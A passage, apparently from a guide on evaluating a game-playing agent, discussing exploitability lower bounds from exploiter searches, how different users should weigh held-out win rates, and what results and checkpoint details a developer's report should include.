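| Opponents not covered | The claim does not extend to people, opponents that can practice against the agent, teams of more than one, or matches that start from unusual positions. |

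Since the game is symmetric, its value is a 50 percent win rate. The final agent wins only 36 percent of its games against the best new exploiter, so its exploitability is at least 0.14, compared with at least 0.33 before the repair. The repair may have helped, but the difference between these lower bounds doesn't measure the improvement, because the second search could have missed a stronger exploiter.

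A company that wants an opponent for casual players would look mainly at the 71 percent and then test the agent with people, because the pool contains no human players. The organizer of a tournament with prize money should give more weight to the 64 percent, since players there would have a reason to practice against the agent. The evaluator should also replay the pairing with the worst held-out result before looking for a cause, because with only 50 matches per opponent, the lowest of 40 results is partly bad luck.

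The developer should attach the full table of results by opponent, the result for every exploiter seed, and videos chosen by a fixed rule. For example, recording every hundredth held-out match would give 20 videos, and the developer could add some losses to the exploiter under a separate label. The report should also identify the exact checkpoint, because further training changes the policy and the old results might no longer apply.
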